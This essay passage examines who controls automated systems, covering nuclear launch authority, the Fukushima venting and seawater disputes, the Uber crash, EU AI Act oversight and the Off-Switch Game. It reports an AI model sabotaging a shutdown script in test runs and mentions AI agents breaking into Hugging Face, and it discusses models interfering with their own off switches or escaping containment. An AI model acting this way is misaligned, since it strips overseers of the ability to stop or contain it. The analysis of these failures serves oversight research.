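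Good supervision is also hard to sustain, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, including Baum, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. A redesigned interface made the work more varied but did not remove that uncertainty. The lecturer had used the feedback to update the assistant only once, so part of the problem lay in how the university organised the task. The study is small, but a supervisor who never sees a correction take effect has little reason to keep looking for errors.

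The two articles overlap. Article 22 allows fully automated decisions in some cases, such as with a person's explicit consent, but then gives that person a right to human intervention, which is a form of correction. Article 14 includes a gate for some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

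The AI Act's Article 14 duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. On either timetable, regulators have had little or no time to show how they will judge whether supervision is effective.

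## Are the hard questions political and organisational?

A law can require a person to approve or supervise a machine without specifying whom that person answers to or what happens if they refuse. Several writers conclude from gaps like this that questions of authority and organisation are harder than building the lock or the override.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2019) calls the legal and technical problems of keeping control of AI "fairly well understood and amenable to engineering". Bryson thinks the real problem is finding the political will to hold somebody accountable for what AI systems do. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Peter Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee that in nuclear command "hardware is trumped by software, and software is trumped by wetware". Feaver's hardware is the lock, the software is the rules about who holds the codes, and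 the wetware is the people who apply those rules.

Heather Roff, who helped develop the idea of "meaningful human control" over weapons, takes a similar view in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Roff argues that human control consists of rules, processes and institutions rather than a person firing every weapon, and that the real dispute is about how much authority commanders may delegate.

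In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Engineers already know how to build a lock that needs a person's approval and an override that lets a person stop a machine.
2. No technical fact determines the default, because the right default depends on whose losses count and for how much.
3. Every lock needs someone to hold the key, someone to take over if that person is gone, and a rule for disputes.
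4. Organisations change how a design works, through the pace of work, the number of staff and the way they assign blame.

If all four are true, political and organisational questions will remain after the engineering problems are solved. We can conclude that those questions are harder than the engineering only if the engineering problems have actually been solved.

### Can engineers already build the controls?

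For older machines, the hard questions are mostly political and organisational. Kennedy's first locks for nuclear weapons were simple devices, and reactors have shut themselves down for decades. Feaver adds that engineers could have taken people out of the nuclear launch sequence long ago. Successive leaders decided against it because they thought it foolhardy.

However, a lock is easy to build only when it has something simple to check, such as whether two numbers match. A Patriot battery has to tell a missile from a friendly aircraft, and in 2003 its computers twice got this wrong. Clearer lines of authority might have made the crews more cautious, but would not have corrected the computers' errors.

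Stopping a machine is also harder when the machine can interfere with the switch, a problem that designers of reactor trips never had to consider. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, even though the researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial and is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

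In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when a machine would have an incentive to leave its off switch enabled. The machine can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. Let *u* be the value of the action to that person, which the machine can only estimate. Acting is worth the average of *u*, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, they stop every harmful action, so waiting is worth the average of max(*u*, 0), which is never less than the value of either other choice.

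The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, so that acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person wrongly stops good actions and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

The machine does better by waiting if *e*, the chance that the person errs, is below 40%. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. A very confident machine therefore has little reason to defer to a fallible person. The result also assumes that the machine pursues the person's interests and is uncertain what they are. Training a model by rewarding it for finishing tasks does not guarantee either condition.

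A switch outside the model, such as one that blocks its credentials, works without the model's cooperation, but only as long as the model cannot reach the switch or run somewhere else. Containing the model is a security problem, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that developers have not solved it.

### Who decides what silence means?

Writing for the Modern War Institute, Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, imagines an armed drone that predicts an enemy vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and prompts its operators to approve a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. With one second left and no answer, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco argues that a public debate about the operator's control would overlook the drone's designers and the planner who allowed it to strike in that area.

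One of those people must have decided that an unanswered request counts as permission. Whether that was the right choice depends on how much harm to civilians somebody would accept to keep an enemy from escaping, not on the drone's sensors.

The best objection is that technical facts sometimes make the choice of values almost irrelevant. In the illustrative reactor figures, a missed trip was 10,000 times as harmful as a needless one. If one signal in 100 is genuine, an owner who put the ratio at only 100 would still want the reactor to trip by default, though only just. Time pressure can have the same effect, as on the ship with only 17 seconds to launch an interceptor, but its captain still has to decide whether to use automatic fire near an airliner's route.

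Better engineering can also reduce the number of cases that people disagree about. Suppose two governments adopt the two thresholds from the earlier warship example, 5% and 89%, for firing by default. They disagree about every target whose probability of being a missile falls between those thresholds. If a poor sensor leaves 60 targets in 100 in that range and a better one leaves 10, the governments have a sixth as many cases to argue about, even though neither has changed its values.

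The hard questions are therefore partly political and organisational. Engineering cannot show how much a life or a lost ship should count, but it can reduce the number of decisions that depend on the answer.

### The keyholder and the sane president

In Radiolab's radio documentary *Nukes* (2017), the historian Alex Wellerstein says that nobody asked President Harry Truman whether to bomb Japan. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman learned that a third bomb would be ready in about a week and ordered that nobody drop another without the president's permission. Civilian guards later kept the bombs' plutonium cores away from the military, so a bomb could not explode until civilians brought its core. This safeguard stopped working when engineers designed small weapons with non-removable cores, which reopened the question of who controlled the weapons.

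According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), Kennedy saw no logical reason why the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that "history had given him this power."

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles when he asked what would happen if the president misused that power. He told Radiolab that he was satisfied with the checks on launch crews but found a "complete void" where the checks on the president should have been. His instructor asked him to put the question in writing. Hering wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would have to trust the judgement of one man.

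The Air Force removed Hering from the course about six days before graduation and later discharged him. It told him he did not need to know how to tell whether an order was lawful. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that he replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". Bruce Blair told the magazine's writer that nobody had yet answered Hering's question.

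According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Service members must still refuse illegal orders. PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017) reports that Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, told senators that this duty applies to nuclear orders too.

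Launch crews check only whether an order is authentic. Knight-Boyle points out that senior officers at the command centre and Strategic Command therefore have to judge whether it is legal. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexplained order should ask for more information rather than refuse. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Greg Weaver, a former senior official interviewed by Knight-Boyle, is not very worried about a president who orders a launch out of nowhere, but he sees little protection against one who behaves erratically during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

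Two senior officials tried to add their own check on a president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Richard Nixon's behaviour, told commanders to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, gave similar instructions near the end of President Donald Trump's first term. Neither man had the legal authority to block an order, so officers were not obliged to follow their instructions.

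Several proposals would create a formal check:

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu | Congress, before a nuclear first strike | It could conflict with the president's powers in a war already under way |
| Bill by Representative Scott Peters | The defense secretary, who would certify that a first-strike order is valid and legal | The president appoints the defense secretary |
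| Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman's plan | The defense secretary and attorney general, or their deputies, except during an enemy attack | Somebody has to decide whether an attack has begun |
| General two-person rule | A second senior official, for every launch | The official may be dead, out of reach or unwilling |

Knight-Boyle doubts that any of these would work better than sole authority and concludes that only abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the risk. But the danger that a second official cannot be found applies mainly to retaliation, where it could prevent a response. When the United States is not under attack, an absent official would only delay a first strike. The case for requiring a second person is therefore much stronger for a first strike, although the constitutional objections remain.

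Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argue that the war with Iran should alert military and civilian leaders to the danger that the president will use nuclear weapons unwisely. Kos, in *A Sobering Duty*, finds that past presidents generally tried to avoid using nuclear weapons and consulted their advisers about it, but did not always follow the advice.

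One objection to the premise is that engineering can ease a dispute over who should hold the keys, even though it cannot settle it. Feaver thinks the best reforms would give the president and advisers more time, and suggests better missile defences and communications. A president who expected the defences to stop a small attack could wait and consult more people. Knight-Boyle replies that such defences have political effects too, because Russia and China cite them as a reason for building new weapons. More reliable communications do not have this drawback, and would make it easier to reach a second official if the law required one.

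### Assertive and delegative control

A state that fears losing its leaders in an attack has to decide whether anyone else may launch. Under *assertive* control, the central authority keeps the ability to launch, so the weapons stay unusable if contact fails. Under *delegative* control, the people holding the weapons can use them without hearing from the centre. Engineers say the first arrangement "fails safe" and the second "fails deadly".

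Feaver's research helped establish these terms. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, objects to sorting states into two groups. Every nuclear state eventually has to give somebody the physical ability to launch, even if it never gives them permission to decide. What differs is when it does so:

| When the state hands over the ability to launch | Narang's examples | Reason or danger |
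|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | The United States in the Cold War; Britain's submarines | The state trusts its crews and procedures, but has to rely on them every day |
| Early in a crisis | Probably Pakistan and North Korea | The state fears losing contact, and troops with little practice suddenly control usable weapons |
| In the middle of a war | South Africa before it gave up its weapons | The state displays or tests a weapon to obtain help from a stronger country |
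| Late in a war | Probably China | The state trusts its command system to survive an attack |

Much of this is inference, because governments keep their command systems secret. The argument about keyholders depends on timing, because a lock that is reassuring in peacetime can be useless in a crisis. Pakistan is thought to store its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime. If Indian forces mobilised, Narang expects Pakistan to assemble short-range weapons and send them towards the front, where there might be few physical controls to stop their crews from firing.

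According to War on the Rocks, states also move between assertive and delegative control depending on how urgent a response seems, civil-military relations, and domestic politics.

### Work-arounds and second checks

The more tightly senior officials restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to invent work-arounds, which the officials may not know about or understand. Feaver calls this the "paradox of control".

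Scott Sagan describes an example in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles into service at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The design required launch votes from separate centres, but not all of the centres were ready, so officers improvised a way to launch without the missing vote. They wanted the force to be usable in an emergency, but their workaround removed a safeguard against unauthorised launch.

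Sagan compared two theories of accidents. One holds that organisations can run dangerous technology very safely through training, backup equipment and learning from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Sagan thought the history of US nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's theory better. Organisations often learned little from near misses because the people involved had reasons to hide them or play them down. In later work, Sagan added that a second check can make people less careful if each relies on the other.

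US nuclear forces have nevertheless avoided an accidental detonation or launch for eight decades. That record fits either theory, because it could result from good organisation, luck or both.

### Fukushima: venting and seawater

The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan shows how a dispute over authority can become mixed up with broken equipment. The account below draws on the 2012 reports of two inquiries, one set up by the Japanese government and the other by parliament.

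On 11 March a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off almost all its electricity. In Unit 1, steam raised the pressure in the containment, the sealed vessel around the reactor. Venting the steam would keep the containment from bursting but release radioactive material over the surrounding towns. The plant's accident procedures let Masao Yoshida, the plant manager, order venting. His employer, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also sought the agreement of its president and the government.

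| Time on 12 March | Event at Unit 1 |
|---|---|
| 00:06 | Yoshida tells staff to prepare to vent |
| About 01:30 | The government agrees |
| 06:50 | The industry minister formally orders TEPCO to vent |
| About 07:10 to 08:00 | Prime Minister Naoto Kan visits the plant |
| About 09:00 | Staff set out to open the valves after hearing that nearby residents have left |
| About 14:30 | The pressure falls, a sign that venting has worked |
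| 15:36 | Hydrogen explodes in the reactor building |

More than 14 hours passed between Yoshida's instruction and the fall in pressure, and getting permission took less than an hour and a half of that. Staff had to work in darkness without power for the valves, and had no written procedure for venting in those conditions. High radiation forced one team to turn back. Staff also waited for residents to leave, which delayed the venting but protected them from the release. Kan suspected that TEPCO was stalling and went to the plant to press for action, and the minister ordered the venting, but neither step restored power to the valves.

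The argument over seawater was more clearly about authority. Seawater could cool the reactor but would ruin it. At 14:54 on 12 March, with fresh water running out, Yoshida told staff to prepare to pump in seawater. The explosion damaged their hoses, so pumping didn't start until 19:04. Kan's advisers were still discussing whether seawater might restart the chain reaction. A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office phoned Yoshida and told him to stop until Kan had agreed, and company headquarters supported the instruction.

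Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to ignore the order he was about to give. He then ordered a halt, loudly enough for headquarters to hear over a video link, and the pumping continued. TEPCO did not reveal this until late May.

Yoshida's disobedience kept water flowing to a damaged reactor, but the case does not show that the on-site manager should always have the final say. The next morning he followed advice relayed from the prime minister's office to use fresh water in Unit 3 instead of the seawater that staff had prepared. The fresh water ran out after about three hours, and staff took almost another hour to restore the flow with seawater. If a system depends on a manager knowing which instructions to ignore, it has no reliable way to settle disputes.

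The parliamentary inquiry called Fukushima "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed close ties between TEPCO and its regulators for years of neglected precautions. But some of the causes were technical. Unit 1 had a cooling system that could work without pumps. Its designers had made certain valves close if their control circuit lost power, because a loss of power might mean a pipe had broken. When the tsunami flooded the batteries, this fail-safe feature shut off cooling that the reactor needed. Managers believed for hours that the system was still working.

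Better equipment could also have made the decision to vent less contentious. After the Three Mile Island accident, Sweden required its reactors to have filtered vents that would keep almost all the radioactive caesium out of the air. The Swedish designs include a disc that bursts under pressure, so the containment can vent without power or an order. The filter greatly reduces the harm from a needless release, which makes automatic venting easier for residents and the plant's owner to accept. Requiring the equipment was still a political decision, but Sweden's engineers gave the government a better option than Kan had.

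### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island.

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and kept changing its classification of her. Uber switched off the car's original emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, to keep the two from conflicting, and relied on the person behind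 the wheel to intervene.

That person, who was on the loop, was watching a video on a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The safety board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

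The driver bore some blame, since someone watching the road would probably have seen Herzberg in time. But the company had created a job that people do badly, removed the second person and disabled a backup. Punishing only the driver gives a company little reason to change any of that.

Blame can also affect whether people override the default. Suppose the guard in the computer room would lose his job for cancelling a discharge during a real fire, but would face no penalty for letting the timer run out during a false alarm. He would have a good reason to do nothing whenever he was unsure, so he would hardly ever use the cancel button, even though it worked.

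### Asking what the person is for

Lawmakers can create the same problem by requiring a human without giving that person a clear job. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm has weaknesses, add a person to make up for them, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. But the combination has its own problems, such as automation bias and awkward transfers of control. Citing a survey by Ben Green, Crootof and colleagues note that more than forty US government policies require people to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions.

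They distinguish nine roles:

| Role | What the person is for |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Finding and fixing errors, bias or a poor fit with the situation |
| Resilience | Keeping things working, or stopping them safely, when the machine fails |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for a decision |
| Dignitary | Ensuring that people deal with a human rather than only a machine |
| Accountability | Being answerable for the result |
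| Stand-in | Representing human values, or showing that someone has addressed a concern |
| Friction | Slowing the process down |
| "Warm body" | Preserving a human job |
| Interface | Helping users deal with the machine |

The roles need different designs. A guard who is there to correct mistakes needs a camera and enough time to use it. If the guard is there only to slow the process down, a timer might work as well. A guard who is there mainly to be accountable needs real power to affect the result, or the role becomes a moral crumple zone.

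Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole system of people and machines, and give the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples. Their advice also shows a weakness in the fourth premise, because human-factors engineers study displays, workload and staffing as part of a design, so organisational problems are not always separate from engineering ones. The Army and Navy used automatic air defences differently because of training and doctrine, but better displays and identification equipment would have helped both services.

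### Can a rival check a promise of human control?

A government's promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches can reassure a rival only if the rival believes it. The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Representative Lieu and Senator Markey asked Trump to obtain such a commitment from China's president, Xi Jinping. Xi had already agreed to a joint statement with President Biden making this commitment in 2024.

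Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, see no simple way to verify these promises. Inspectors can see whether a country stores its warheads away from its missiles. Software is much harder to check, because even a government willing to reveal it could replace it after the inspectors left. Permanent access would show only that a person had to press a button, not whether that person would question a computer's warning.

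A rival may still have some reason to believe the promise, because leaders who fear an accident or dislike giving up power want to keep people in charge anyway. That motive is strongest in peacetime. In a crisis, a government that feared a strike on its leaders might decide that automatic retaliation was worth the risk, and its rival could not see the change.

Saltini and Pan also argue that a promise of human control does not limit the risk of an accident. They suggest that governments agree on a maximum probability instead, such as one accidental launch in 10 million years. They borrow the method from reactor regulators, who trace each chain of failures that could lead to an accident and multiply the probabilities along it.

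Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an attack once a year. Other equipment fails to catch the error one time in 100, analysts then miss it one time in 10, and leaders act on it one time in 1,000. The risk is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/1,000, or one in a million per year, which is ten times the limit. If the analysts trusted the equipment so much that they caught nothing, the risk would be a hundred times the limit.

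The method shows where a person's check matters and how much safety is lost if that check becomes a formality. Its estimate of the total risk is much less trustworthy, because nobody can measure how often leaders would act on a false warning. The historical record is also too short to confirm the estimate: no country has launched a nuclear weapon by accident in the 81 years since 1945, but this rules out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 4% a year. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. A rival would also have to trust the figures, so the numerical limit would be about as hard to verify as the promise it would replace.

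### Simple devices and learned systems

For simple devices, the argument holds almost entirely. A coded lock, a reactor trip and a cancel button all have a clear task, and engineers can test whether they perform it. The hardest remaining questions are whose order counts and who may refuse it, which Hering and Yoshida faced. Cases like the valves at Fukushima are exceptions, because their designers chose a safe state that suited a different emergency from the one that occurred.

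For learned systems, the hard questions are only partly political and organisational. Somebody still has to choose the default, hold the key and answer for mistakes. But a government could settle all of that and still have a model that misreads a radar signal or interferes with its own shutdown. The technical uncertainty also makes the political questions harder. Two governments may agree that a weapon should fire by default only above a certain probability, then find that nobody knows how far to trust the model's estimate of it.

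Some controls on AI, such as a chip that needs a licence or a service that blocks an agent's credentials, are closer to a coded lock than to the model they control. If engineers can make such a lock secure and stop the model from getting round it, the main dispute will again be about who controls the lock. Bryson's own proposal relies on this kind of separation between lock and model, since it allows complex AI systems only with enough documentation, testing and "ring fencing". Ring fencing is still one of the hard problems for models that run across many computers and can gain access to others on their own.
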